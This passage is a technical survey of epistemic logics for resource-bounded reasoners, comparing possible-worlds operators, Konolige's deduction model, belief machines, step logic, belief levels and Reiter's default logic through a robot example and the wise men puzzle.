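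One challenge is expressing knowledge of what something is, as in "Pat knows Mike's telephone number". Modal logicians can write this as ∃x K(telephone(Mike) = x), with K for Pat's knowledge. McCarthy anticipates this answer and objects only that a quantifier outside the operator is "likely to be a nuisance". Hintikka had already treated "knowing who" in this way in 1962, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more recent logics for knowing what, how and why. One drawback, according to the Encyclopedia, is that some well-known modal logics with quantifiers have no complete set of axioms, whereas first-order logic does.

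New modalities are harder to accommodate. People invent notions such as owing money, or the obligations that the Bill of Rights places on the US government. McCarthy thinks that adding a modality should be no harder than adding a predicate, and that a program should be able to do it itself. Modal logicians can combine operators, as in "I want him to believe that I know he has lied", but a person has to add each new operator from outside the logic. McCarthy also wants functions whose values are modalities, but standard modal logics have no terms that stand for operators.

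McCarthy's most technical challenge is to prove that someone doesn't know something. The table for the wise men assumes eight worlds. Nothing the men have seen or heard rules out that man 1 knows his colour, since his spot is white and he might have seen it in a mirror. McCarthy's first-order axioms rule this out by asserting that enough worlds exist. If man 2 or man 3 has a white spot, man 1 has an accessible world in which his own spot is white and another in which it is black.

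A modal logic with C can say the same. If p₁ means that man 1's spot is white, and so on, two formulas describe man 1's initial ignorance:

- C¬K₁¬p₁
- C((p₂ ∨ p₃) → ¬K₁p₁)

Two similar formulas describe each of the others. Modal logicians can represent the men's answers with announcement operators, where [φ!]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful public announcement of φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* solves a puzzle about dates this way, deleting worlds after each statement.

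McCarthy's other puzzle shows why he also wanted quantifiers. Someone chooses two numbers from 2 to 99 and tells Mr S their sum and Mr P their product. Mr P says that he doesn't know the numbers. Mr S replies that he knew Mr P didn't, and that he doesn't know them either. Mr P says that he now knows them, and Mr S says that he does too. The numbers are 4 and 13. Describing what the two men don't know at the start requires saying that every pair with the right sum is possible for Mr S and every pair with the right product is possible for Mr P. Without quantifiers, this takes a conjunction of thousands of formulas. An operator for "all I know" would help, but McCarthy says that we also need "all I know about the value of x".

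These examples show that first-order logic is often more convenient, but not that modal logic must fail. They also don't remove the assumption that agents reason perfectly. McCarthy's axioms describe the wise men by their accessible worlds, so the men are perfect reasoners in his notation too.

### Why the agent believes every consequence

A short proof from the rule for the operator shows that an agent reasons perfectly. If the agent believes some sentences and ψ is a logical consequence of them, the agent also believes ψ.

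1. Each of the sentences is true in every accessible world.
2. Each world obeys the ordinary rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if", so ψ is true in any world where all the sentences are true.
3. So ψ is true in every accessible world, and the agent believes ψ.

This result is called logical omniscience. The argument doesn't depend on which worlds are accessible, so dropping T, 4 or 5 doesn't prevent the result. The agent also believes every tautology, because tautologies are true in all worlds. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it has no accessible worlds and believes everything. If two sentences are equivalent, the agent believes both or neither. In Reichgelt's example, anyone who believes that it is raining also believes that arithmetic is incomplete and it is raining.

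Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, separates seven conditions that people call logical omniscience. The robot meets only two. Its final stock is closed under modus ponens, and it has both halves of every conjunction it holds only because it holds no conjunctions. It fails the other five because it has p but neither p ∨ q nor ¬¬p, has no tautologies, and never gets u.

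Hintikka first defended the logic as a description of what an agent can defensibly deny. He argued that someone who knows the premises of a valid argument could be brought to accept the conclusion, so it would be irrational for them to keep denying that they know it. Jago replies that some arguments are too long for any agent to follow, and that some agents reject classical logic. If we replace "an argument the agent would accept" with "a proof", the defence shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and no longer gives a reason to think that the agent knows it.

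Other defenders say that the logic describes ideal agents, or the information implicit in what real agents know. These readings are harmless in the wise men puzzle, which assumes perfect reasoning, but not in every application. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention computer security, which often depends on an attacker's inability to factor a large number. A logically omniscient attacker would know the factors.

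Moore treats omniscience as a rule of thumb, by which we assume that people know what follows from their knowledge unless we have evidence to the contrary. We have such evidence about the robot, so the assumption doesn't apply to it.

### The robot's six claims with an operator

Let B mean "the robot believes", and assume that it believes its six premises. Since u follows from them, Bu is true, although the robot never derives u. The other claims do better or worse:

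| Claim | What the operator says |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot holds p as a premise. | Bp is true, but so is Br. B doesn't distinguish premises from conclusions. |
| 2. The robot can derive r. | Br is true and follows by using axiom K twice. |
| 3. The robot has r by step 2 but not by step 1. | B has no place for a step. |
| 4. The robot never derives u. | ¬Bu contradicts the assumption that the robot believes its premises. |
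| 5. Everything the robot derives is true. | Bφ → φ covers each sentence separately. |
| 6. The robot assumes v unless it can derive ¬v. | ¬B¬v doesn't follow from a list of what the robot believes. |

The operator gives the right result for claim 2, but that result doesn't depend on the robot's rule. The same argument shows that both Br and Bu are true.

We could write claim 3 as B₂r ∧ ¬B₁r, using a separate operator for each step (B₀, B₁ and B₂). But r already follows from the premises, so B₀r is true before the robot has done anything. After step 1 the robot has q and q → r but not r, which axiom K rules out.

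Claim 5 works better in Moore's translation, where the single formula Acc(robot, w₀, w₀) is enough. If the robot can't rule out the actual world, then everything it believes is true. Omniscience isn't a problem here, because all the consequences of true premises are true, whether or not the robot derives them.

Claim 6 has two problems. To show that the robot doesn't believe ¬v, we have to state that it has only the six premises, as with the wise men's ignorance. If we add the premises s → ¬v and t → ¬v, the operator implies that the robot believes ¬v, although the robot can't derive ¬v.

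### Explicit belief, awareness and impossible worlds

The first repairs keep possible worlds but add a narrower kind of belief. In 1984 Levesque distinguished implicit belief, which is omniscient, from explicit belief. For explicit belief he replaced worlds with situations, which can leave a sentence without a truth value or make it both true and false. Suppose that in some situation s and t are each both true and false, and u isn't true. Then s ∨ t is true there, and so are s → u and t → u, because s and t are also false. Explicit belief in the robot's premises therefore doesn't imply explicit belief in u, which is the result we wanted.

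Explicit belief in q doesn't follow from explicit belief in p and p → q either, for the same reason, so Levesque's agent isn't guaranteed to follow modus ponens, the robot's only rule. But if the agent explicitly believes p, it also explicitly believes p ∨ q and ¬¬p, which the robot lacks. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) points out that the agent's explicit beliefs are also closed under conjunction, so it believes p ∧ q whenever it believes both p and q.

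In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) extended Levesque's logic to several agents and proposed two alternatives. One, local reasoning, treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own beliefs. The agent believes whatever at least one of these minds believes. We could give one mind p, p → q and q → r, and put each of the other three premises in a separate mind. The robot then believes r but not u, because no mind has all the premises needed to derive u. But each mind still believes everything that follows from its own premises, so the robot also believes ¬¬p and p ∧ q. We also had to know what the robot derives before we could choose the right grouping.

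Their other alternative adds a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is aware of it and the sentence is true in every accessible world. This doesn't help if being aware of a sentence just means having the concepts in it, because the letter u occurs in the robot's premises, so the robot is aware of u and believes it. But we can choose the set freely, and if we choose the robot's actual stock at each step, the logic gives the right answers to claims 2, 3 and 4. We still have to work out these sets by applying modus ponens ourselves, because the logic has no rule for getting from one set to the next.

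Awareness also leaves the agent's knowledge of itself largely unchanged. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) refines the approach by requiring more for explicit knowledge than awareness and implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge then avoids omniscience but still satisfies axiom 4, so whenever the agent explicitly knows something, it explicitly knows that it does.

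Another repair is to drop the assumption that every accessible world is logically possible. Hintikka proposed this in 1975, arguing that people who don't see all the consequences of their knowledge have to consider some options that contain hidden contradictions. If we add an impossible world where the robot's eight sentences are true and u is not, the robot no longer believes u.

Hintikka wanted a principled way to add such worlds. Jago explains that Hintikka compared a world to an urn from which we draw individuals to test a sentence with quantifiers. In an impossible world, the contents of the urn change between draws, but so subtly that only a sentence with many nested quantifiers reveals the change. This gives a measure of how hard a contradiction is to notice. But the robot's sentences contain no quantifiers, so they behave in Hintikka's impossible worlds just as they do in ordinary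 ones, and the robot believes u again.

If we allow arbitrary impossible worlds, or arbitrary awareness sets, we can describe any agent at all. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that for every finite set of sentences, both approaches have a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. No axiom about knowledge then holds in all models, not even K. Some limits return if the agent must consider at least one logically possible world. For example, it can't know both p and ¬p, but it still doesn't have to use modus ponens. A robot that has p and p → q and never gets q fits the logic as well as ours does, so we have to describe the agent's rules to rule it out.

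## How can a logic state which conclusions a limited agent reaches, and when?

An observer must work out what the robot derives before fitting an awareness set or an impossible world to it. Another group of logics builds the agent's own rules into the meaning of "believes", so the rules determine that the robot derives r and never derives u. Some of these logics can also express how much reasoning a conclusion takes.

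### An agent as premises plus rules

Konolige's deduction model is an early example. "Belief and Incompleteness", an appendix to Moore's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), explains the model. It represents an agent by a deduction structure ⟨B, R⟩, where B is a set of base sentences and R is a set of inference rules. The agent believes exactly the sentences it can derive from B with R. If B contains the robot's six premises and R contains only modus ponens, the agent believes the robot's eight sentences, which include r but not u.

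Konolige doesn't require the rules to be complete, but each must be computable, work from a limited number of premises and never lead from truths to a falsehood. Because the premises are sentences the agent has, no rule lets the agent draw a conclusion from the absence of a belief, as claim 6 requires.

Konolige writes [a]φ for "agent a believes φ". To prove such formulas, the observer uses the attachment rule:

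If agent a's rules lead from φ₁, …, φₙ to ψ, then ([a]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [a]φₙ) → [a]ψ.

The observer removes the operator from the sentences and applies the agent's own rules to them. Modus ponens derives r from p, p → q and q → r in two steps. One use of the attachment rule then proves claim 2, that the robot can derive r. With quoted sentences, the observer's prover needed twelve steps.

The attachment rule proves every valid implication of the form "if a believes φ₁, …, φₙ, then a believes ψ". If a's rules do not lead from φ₁, …, φₙ to ψ, an agent with the same rules and exactly those sentences as its base believes all of them but not ψ. The implication is false for that agent, so it is not valid.

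Different agents can have different rules. John's view of Sue's rules can also differ from her actual rules, and the logic has a separate set for each such view. Konolige suggests that a tutoring program could start with weak rules for a novice and strengthen them as the novice learns. An agent's view of itself can also be incomplete, so in Konolige's basic system [a]φ (a believes φ) doesn't imply [a][a]φ (a believes that it believes φ).

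*A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) proves that the logic is sound and complete, and that the deduction model becomes a modal logic with possible-worlds semantics when the agents' rules are complete. Logical omniscience is therefore a special case of the deduction model. For example, a robot with the same six premises and a complete set of rules would believe u, as it would under the possible-worlds operator.

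### Chess players and a not-so-wise man

Konolige introduces the problem with two programs that are about to play chess. They agree that because they know the rules, they must know whether White can force a win, and so have no reason to play. Each step needed to settle the question is easy, but no computer could carry out all of them.

To describe a more realistic player, Konolige gives it a rule for working out the value of a position from the positions that can follow it. The position is worth as much as the best of these if it is the player's turn, and as much as the worst if it is the opponent's. With unlimited use of this rule, the player could derive the value of the opening position. Konolige restricts the rule to positions at most N moves deep in the search. A player that applies the restricted rule wherever it can is an ordinary chess program with a limited search.

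His other example changes the puzzle of the three wise men. The king now questions the men in turn, and men 1 and 2 say that they don't know their colours. A wise man 3 would now conclude that his own spot is white:

1. Suppose my spot is black.
2. Man 2 can see it. He can reason that if his own spot were black too, man 1 would have seen two black spots and known his own colour.
3. Man 1 didn't know, so man 2 would know that his own spot is white.
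4. Man 2 didn't know, so my spot is not black.

In Konolige's version, man 3 instead says that he doesn't know, "but if the second of us were wiser, I would know it". He doubts that man 2 can do the reasoning in lines 2 and 3. A possible-worlds logic can't express this doubt, because all its agents reason perfectly. In the deduction model, man 3 can attribute weaker inference rules to man 2.

Konolige gives several ways to limit man 2's reasoning. Man 2 might be unable to use negated sentences about belief, such as "man 1 doesn't know that his spot is white". He could still work out what man 1 would conclude from seeing two black spots, but he couldn't use the fact that man 1 reached no conclusion. A weaker man 2 has no rules for reasoning about other people's beliefs. Or man 2 might have good enough rules but ignore what the others can see because he thinks it irrelevant. Konolige represents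 this by stopping him from using conditionals that link the colour of a spot to someone's belief about it.

### What closure hides

A belief set in the deduction model is closed under the agent's rules, so the agent believes everything it can derive from its beliefs with those rules. After step 1, the robot has q and q → r but not r. No deduction structure with modus ponens has this belief set, so the operator can't express claim 3, that the robot has r by step 2 but not by step 1. It can't express claim 1 either, because [robot]p and [robot]r are both true even though only p is a premise.

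Konolige requires closure because it keeps the logic simple. He argues that weaker rules can imitate an agent that stops early, as long as the agent limits each line of reasoning separately, as the chess player does. But he concedes that if a single limit covers all of an agent's reasoning, deduction structures describe the agent only approximately, and one belief operator is not enough.

He also hints at a way to count steps within the model, which Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, describe and reject. The agent labels each sentence with the number of times it has used modus ponens to get it, and its only rule is:

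From D(k) ∧ φ and D(l) ∧ (φ → ψ), one can infer D(k + l + 1) ∧ ψ if k + l + 1 ≤ n.

If the robot's premises all have the label D(0) and n is 1, it gets D(1) ∧ q but can't go on to D(2) ∧ r. That is the right result, but Kaplan and Schubert object that the rule isn't sound. The symbol ∧ only joins two separate claims, so it doesn't attach D(1) to q, and nothing in the premises makes D(1) true. The robot could also have a sentence such as D(5) ∧ φ ∧ D(8), which has no meaning as a label. The number of steps is a fact about the robot's reasoning, so it belongs in the observer's language rather than in the sentences the robot reasons with.

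### Any procedure that always answers

Few programs work by applying a list of rules until nothing new appears. They may store information as maps or graphs, and they usually have some way of deciding when to give up. Kaplan and Schubert therefore replace the rules with an arbitrary program, which they call a belief machine. It has two functions:

- TELL(S, φ) is the state the machine goes into when it is in state S and receives the sentence φ.
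- ASK(S, φ) is "yes" or "no", and the machine must always reach an answer.

An agent believes φ if its machine answers "yes" to φ. Kaplan and Schubert intend this definition to cover what an agent can see without conscious effort. Most people would say they already knew that Copenhagen is north of Rome, even if they had never thought about it. They would not say the same about 97 being prime, because they would have to work that out.

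If all agents have the same kind of machine, an observer can predict another agent's beliefs by simulation. The observer tells a new machine the sentences φ₁, …, φₙ that the agent believes and asks it about ψ. If the answer is "yes", the observer concludes that the agent believes ψ. The observer may know only some of the agent's beliefs, so there is a risk that the others would change the answer. Kaplan and Schubert prove that simulation is sound if the machine meets three constraints:

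1. **Closure.** Telling the machine something it already believes doesn't change what it believes.
2. **Finite basis.** Whatever the machine believes, a new machine could come to believe the same things by receiving a finite list of sentences, accepting each one and giving up no beliefs on the way.
3. **Commutativity.** If a machine can accept a list of sentences in this way, it can accept the list in any order, and it ends up with the same beliefs.

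Suppose the agent believes φ₁, …, φₙ. By the second constraint, some list L would give a new machine all the agent's beliefs. By the first constraint, if that machine then received φ₁, …, φₙ, its beliefs would not change. By the third constraint, it could receive φ₁, …, φₙ before L and end up with the same beliefs. The observer's simulated machine receives only φ₁, …, φₙ, and receiving L afterward would only add beliefs. So the agent believes everything the simulated machine believes.

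The robot meets all three constraints if its machine applies modus ponens until nothing new appears. Suppose instead that the machine answers "yes" only to its premises and to what follows from them by one use of modus ponens. From p, p → q and q → r it gets q but not r. If we tell the robot q, which it already believes, it comes to believe r, so it breaks the closure constraint. An observer who knows that the robot believes q and q → r, and simulates it by telling these to a new machine, then wrongly concludes that the robot believes r, because the new machine answers "yes" to r. Kaplan and Schubert point out that Haas's form of simulation doesn't need closure, but the observer must then also know that the agent has begun trying to decide the question.

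Belief machines and deduction structures each allow agents that the other doesn't. A machine can reject a sentence or give up old beliefs. Kaplan and Schubert describe one that stores sentences in the order it learned them and drops some of the old ones when a new sentence contradicts them. This machine still meets the three constraints. A deduction structure has no way to choose which beliefs to drop, so an agent that learns a contradiction believes it. However, a deduction structure with complete first-order rules can have a belief set that no program can decide. Kaplan and Schubert don't regard this as an advantage, since no such agent could exist.

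Even among machines that accept everything, some have beliefs that no finite set of Konolige's rules can produce. Kaplan and Schubert construct a machine that treats sentences as codes for computer programs. After it receives one sentence, it has finitely many beliefs if the program runs forever and infinitely many if the program stops. If a finite set of rules gave the same beliefs, we could apply the rules to each sentence and notice when they stopped producing new beliefs. We could then list all the programs that run forever, which is impossible. This limit disappears if deduction structures can have infinitely many rules.

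Allowing any procedure also has the drawback that, for some belief machines, no set of inference rules proves everything that is true of all agents with that machine. Kaplan and Schubert give complete rules for a restricted part of the language, which excludes some sentences that quantify into belief, such as "the robot believes of every door that it is locked".

### Counting steps

Perlis and Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin published a logic in 1990 that drops closure and keeps track of time. In their step logic, each inference takes the agent from one numbered step to the next. If it has φ and φ → ψ at step i, it has ψ at step i + 1. Observations can arrive at any step, and nothing stays in the agent's stock unless another rule carries it forward. If the robot has such a rule for every sentence, its reasoning looks like this:

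| Step | New sentences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p, p → q, q → r, s ∨ t, s → u, t → u | premises |
| 1 | q | p and p → q at step 0 |
| 2 | r | q and q → r at step 1 |
| 3 | none | |

The observer writes K(i, 'φ') for "the agent has φ at step i". Claim 3 is then K(2, 'r') ∧ ¬K(1, 'r'), which is similar to its form with the predicate HAS. Claim 4 again needs a proof by induction.

Step logic also lets agents reason about their own progress. In its stronger versions, the agent has a clock and can use K in its own reasoning. At step 2, such a robot could look back and conclude ¬K(1, 'r'), meaning that it did not have r at step 1. This remains true even though it reaches r at step 2.

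Step numbers also remove the contradiction in Bolander's example of the striped block. At step 5, the robot can truthfully think "At step 4 I knew no sentence containing 'striped'". If a sentence D means that the robot doesn't know D at step 4, the robot can prove D at step 9 without contradicting itself.

Sometimes an observer wants to say that an agent could reach a conclusion without saying when. In the 1990s, Ho Ngoc Duc added an operator for this to epistemic logic. ⟨F⟩φ means that φ is true after some course of reasoning by the agent, and [F]φ means that φ is true after every such course. Duc then replaces axiom K, which closes beliefs under modus ponens immediately, with a weaker principle:

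(Bφ ∧ B(φ → ψ)) → ⟨F⟩Bψ

An agent that believes φ and φ → ψ can come to believe ψ, but may not believe it yet. By this principle, the robot can come to believe q, written ⟨F⟩Bq. It still believes q → r at that point, so it can then infer r, and ⟨F⟩Br is also true. Claim 4 becomes ¬⟨F⟩Bu, which means that the robot cannot come to believe u. This claim is false of Duc's own agents, because he assumes that they can eventually work out any logical truth, including the axiom that would lead to u. To describe the robot, we have to drop that assumption.

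Duc's operator doesn't count steps, but a logic can count them by repeating an operator that stands for a single step. If ◇ means "after some possible next step" and □ means "after every possible next step", claim 3 is ◇◇Br ∧ ¬◇Br. These operators also distinguish what an agent can conclude from what it must conclude. In Jago's shop example, the program may or may not have reached the iBook discount after two cycles, so ◇◇B is true of the discount and □□B is false.

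Later logics limit other resources. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) mentions work by Balbiani and colleagues that limits steps of perception and inference, and work by Alechina and colleagues that limits how many formulas an agent can believe at once. If the robot had room for only six sentences, it would have to forget a premise to store q.

### Other limits and what they cost

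Counting steps makes claims precise, but many observers only need to distinguish what an agent can work out from what merely follows logically, and they want a program to be able to check such claims. Logicians measure how hard the checking is by how the time or memory needed grows with the length of the formulas. A problem is in PTIME if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. NP-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a propositional formula true. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, and researchers believe they take longer than NP-complete problems.

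In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed that an agent explicitly knows whatever some algorithm says it knows. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, notes that this covers both Konolige's model and step logic, but is so general that explicit knowledge obeys no interesting laws. He therefore requires the algorithm to be a set of deduction rules, and his logic has three operators:

- Ob(p): the agent observes p.
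- Xφ: the agent can derive φ from its observations with its rules.
- Kφ: φ is true in every state in which the agent would have the same observations.

In Pucella's example, an eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted message m and the key that would decrypt it, but that key is encrypted too. The message is somewhere in the intercepted material, so K(has(m)) is true. The eavesdropper can't extract it, so X(has(m)) is false until the eavesdropper gets the second key, which decrypts the first. With operators for several agents, we can also use K for Alice and X for the eavesdropper to say that Alice knows that the eavesdropper can't work out the secret.

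Each of the agent's rules becomes an axiom about X. Modus ponens, for example, becomes (Xφ ∧ X(φ → ψ)) → Xψ, from which we can prove claim 2. But we can't prove claim 4, that the robot never derives u, from these axioms, because they are also true of agents with additional rules. The observer who used quotation had to add an induction schema for the same reason. Konolige avoids this problem with a second operator, which means "derivable by agent a from exactly these sentences". The observer can deny such a formula after showing that no derivation exists.

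When the rules are not fixed in advance, deciding whether a formula of Pucella's logic can be true is NP-complete for one agent and PSPACE-complete for several. The same is true of ordinary logics of knowledge, so adding the operator X does not raise the complexity class. For a particular set of rules, the complexity also depends on how hard it is to determine what follows from them.

Belief levels limit reasoning by cases instead of all inference. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, write Bₖφ for "the agent believes φ at level k", where k is the number of times it may split into cases. At level 0 it may only simplify, for example by going from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Since p → q amounts to "not p, or q", this is enough to get q and then r. To get u, the agent has to split on whether the key is on the desk:

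- If s is true, s → u gives u.
- If s is false, s ∨ t gives t, and t → u gives u.

So B₀r is true, B₀u is false and B₁u is true. Level 0 fits the robot on claims 2 and 4, but an agent at level 0 can also infer ¬p from ¬q and p → q, which the robot can't do. Level 0 also doesn't show that r comes later than q.

At any fixed level, a program can decide in PTIME whether a query follows from a set of premises. The time is at most proportional to 2ᵏ × nᵏ⁺³, where n is the combined length of the premises and the query. But if k is part of the question, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is harder than deciding whether the query follows at all. Chen and colleagues explain that an agent with few case splits has to use them in the right order. Consider these four premises, which together imply h:

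- a ∨ b ∨ h
- a ∨ ¬b ∨ h
- ¬a ∨ c ∨ h
- ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ h

Two splits are enough if the agent starts with a, because it then splits on c if a is true and on b if a is false. If it starts with b, it may also need to split on both a and c. An agent without a limit can split on everything in any order, so it doesn't have to look for a good order.

Arthaud and Rinard limit how deeply an agent can nest claims about knowledge. An agent of depth 1 can know that Bob knows p, but not that Bob knows that Carol knows p. This kind of limit suits puzzles like the wise men. For a version in which k children have muddy foreheads, Arthaud and Rinard show that a child who solves it must have depth at least k − 1 and know that it has this depth. Understanding a public announcement also uses up as much depth as the announced sentence contains.

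This limit doesn't help with the robot. The sentence u contains no claim about knowledge, so an agent of depth 0 that knows the six premises also knows u. With two or more agents, deciding whether a formula can be true is PSPACE-complete.

*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* makes the simplest distinction, between explicit and implicit belief. An agent explicitly believes the sentences in its belief base, and implicitly believes whatever is true in every situation that fits the base and the agents' common ground. If an agent's base contains only p, and it is common ground that p implies q, the agent implicitly believes q. For the robot, the logic can express claim 1, because p is an explicit belief and r is not. But r and u are both implicit beliefs, so the logic can't express that the robot derives one and not the other. Deciding whether a formula can be true is again PSPACE-complete.

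| Logic | What it distinguishes | Result for the robot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive algorithmic knowledge | what the agent's rules can and can't derive | r but not u | NP-complete for one agent, PSPACE-complete for several |
| Belief levels | how many case splits a conclusion needs | r at level 0, u at level 1 | PTIME at a fixed level, PSPACE-complete otherwise |
| Depth-bounded epistemic logic | how deeply claims about knowledge are nested | r and u at depth 0 | PSPACE-complete for two or more agents |
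| Belief bases | premises and consequences | p explicit, r and u implicit | PSPACE-complete |

More recent work also considers how an agent gets its knowledge. In Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic, an agent that is aware of a consequence of what it knows explicitly knows that consequence, even if it is unaware of the inference that leads there. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* presents a logic in which such an agent need not explicitly know the consequence.

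*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the resources an agent needs to obtain evidence, rather than those it needs to make inferences. Its operators carry a budget of time, memory or energy, and separate what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within that budget. This would suit a robot deciding whether opening the drawer is worth the battery power. It doesn't explain why our robot misses u, because the robot already has all the evidence it needs.

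### Are these operators just quotation?

A supporter of quotation could object that a logic of this kind still quotes sentences and has only hidden the quotation marks. In Konolige's deduction model, as he emphasises, the formulas after the operator denote sentences, "namely themselves", rather than sets of worlds as in possible-worlds semantics. Pucella goes further and translates each formula after the operator X into a term before applying the agent's rules. For example, he turns φ ∧ ψ into a term built with the function "and", as Konolige did in his earlier metalanguage. In Lorini's logic of belief bases, an explicit belief is a member of a set of sentences.

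These operators also depend on exact wording, as quotation does. Pucella warns that if we define φ ∨ ψ as an abbreviation of ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), an agent can't have one without the other, because they are the same formula. Similarly, if p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q, a robot that can use modus ponens on the first can use it on the second. Treating every connective as a separate symbol avoids this problem.

Kaplan and Schubert forbid replacing a name after "believes" with another name for the same thing, so the robot can believe that door d is locked without believing that the fire exit is locked, even if door d is the fire exit. They count "the robot believes of every door that it is locked" as true if, for each door, the robot has the belief under some name. The sentence can therefore be true even if e names one of the doors and the robot doesn't believe Locked(e).

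The objection is right about the meaning of Konolige's operator, Pucella's X and explicit belief in a belief base. [robot]r is true in exactly the same cases as PR(R, 'r'). The objection doesn't apply to belief levels, which treat φ and ¬¬φ alike, or to depth-bounded logic, which keeps possible worlds and only adds a limit on nesting.

The operators still differ from quotation because they allow fewer sentences. Their formulas match the sentences that des Rivières and Levesque call regular, which exclude the paradoxical sentence D. A program can also decide every question in Pucella's logic when the rules are not fixed in advance, whereas no program can do this for a consistent first-order theory that contains even the weak arithmetic Q.

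As with the possible-worlds operator, an observer can state claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true, only one sentence at a time. Konolige's language also has no terms for an agent's rules, so the observer can use the fact that the robot reasons by modus ponens but can't state it. An observer who doesn't know an agent's rules and wants to reason about what they might be still needs names for sentences.

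## When are default or other nonmonotonic rules needed?

Under claim 6, the robot assumes v, that the corridor is clear, unless it can derive ¬v. Konolige's deduction model can't describe such a robot, because none of the model's rules can use the absence of a belief. Claim 4, that the robot never derives u, is also about a missing conclusion, but it doesn't require the robot to reason from that absence. Instead, the observer has to establish that the conclusion is missing, perhaps without a full list of what the robot believes.

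Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Reasoning is nonmonotonic if a new premise can remove an old conclusion. The robot in claim 6 reasons this way, but that doesn't settle whether the observer must too.

### Why an assumption is not an ordinary premise

If we simply add v to the robot's six premises, the robot keeps v after someone tells it that the corridor is blocked, and so has both v and ¬v. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, discuss a more careful attempt, using the rule that university professors teach. Department chairs are an exception, so we might write:

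∀x((Prof(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x)) → Teaches(x))

To apply this rule to Professor Jones, we have to prove that she is not abnormal, and usually we have no information about whether she is. If all we know is that she is a professor, we want to conclude that she teaches, and to withdraw that conclusion if we later learn that she is a chair.

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. He introduced a new kind of inference rule for them, the default rule:

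α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ

The rule lets the agent infer γ from the prerequisite α as long as each justification β₁, …, βₙ is consistent with what the agent believes. "Professors normally teach" becomes Prof(x) : Teaches(x) / Teaches(x). The robot's rule about the corridor is ⊤ : v / v, which has no real prerequisite because the sentence ⊤ is always true.

### Extensions: guessing the beliefs and checking the guess

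What the agent believes depends on which default rules it applies, and which rules it may apply depends on what it believes. Konolige points out that a rule for concluding "I don't believe this" would have to take account of every possible derivation, including those that use the rule's own conclusion. Reiter's way out is to guess the complete set of beliefs and then test the guess. Let W be the ordinary premises and S the guess:

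1. Discard every default rule with a justification that S contradicts.
2. Turn each remaining rule into an ordinary one, "from α, infer γ".
3. Collect everything that follows from W by classical logic and these ordinary rules.

If the operation returns S unchanged, S is called a fixed point of the operation and is an extension of the theory.

Reiter proved that every extension consists of the logical consequences of W together with the conclusions of some of the default rules. The robot has one default rule, so there are only two guesses to test:

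- **W alone.** Its consequences include neither v nor ¬v. We keep the rule, which adds v, so the result differs from the guess.
- **W and v.** We keep the rule again and get the same set back. This is the only extension, so the robot assumes that the corridor is clear.

Now someone tells the robot that the corridor is blocked, which adds ¬v to W:

- **The new W alone.** It contradicts v, so we discard the rule and get the same set back. This is now the only extension.
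- **The new W and v.** These contradict each other, so every sentence follows from them, including ¬v. We discard the rule and get only the consequences of the new W, which differ from the guess.

The robot has lost v and kept q and r, as claim 6 requires.

Brewka and colleagues show that a smallest set containing W and closed under both classical logic and the default rules can include beliefs that nothing supports, although looking for such a set might seem simpler than using Reiter's test. Suppose there are no premises and the only rule is ⊤ : a / b. The consequences of ¬a form such a set, because ¬a prevents the rule from applying, but the agent has no reason to believe ¬a. The set fails Reiter's test because discarding the rule leaves only tautologies.

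### Theories with two extensions or none

Many databases treat a fact as false if they don't list it. For example, if an airline's database lists no direct flight from Chicago to Dallas at five o'clock, the database reports that there is none. Reiter called this the closed-world assumption. Suppose the robot reasons the same way about the key, with the rules ⊤ : ¬s / ¬s ("assume the key is not on the desk") and ⊤ : ¬t / ¬t ("assume it is not in the drawer"). It still has the premise s ∨ t, that the key is on the desk or in the drawer.

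| What the guess adds to W | Rules we keep | Result | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | a contradiction | no |
| ¬s | the rule for ¬s | the same set | yes |
| ¬t | the rule for ¬t | the same set | yes |
| ¬s and ¬t | neither | W alone | no |

In one extension the key is in the drawer, and in the other it is on the desk. A credulous reasoner accepts anything that is in at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what is in all of them, such as u, the claim that the key is in the office.

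A theory can also have no extension. This happens if we replace the robot's rule about the corridor with ⊤ : ¬v / v, which lets us conclude that the corridor is clear if it might not be. If v is not in the guess, we keep the rule and derive v. If v is in the guess, we discard the rule and can no longer derive v.

This can't happen with rules of the form α : β / β, in which the justification is also the conclusion. Reiter called these normal, and a theory whose default rules are all normal has at least one extension. We can build one by repeatedly applying the first rule that adds something new without causing a contradiction. A different order of the rules may lead to a different extension. The rule for claim 6 and the two rules about the key are normal.

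### Autoepistemic logic

Moore put the assumption into the agent's own language instead of its rules. *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* (Moore, 1984) describes the resulting logic as a model of ideally rational agents who reflect on their own beliefs. Its language has an operator K for what the agent believes. The robot's assumption becomes the sentence ¬K¬v → v, which means "if I don't believe that the corridor is blocked, it is clear".

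Moore also defines the agent's beliefs by testing a guess. A set E is an expansion of the theory T if E contains exactly the sentences that follow from these three sources:

- T
- Kφ for every sentence φ in E
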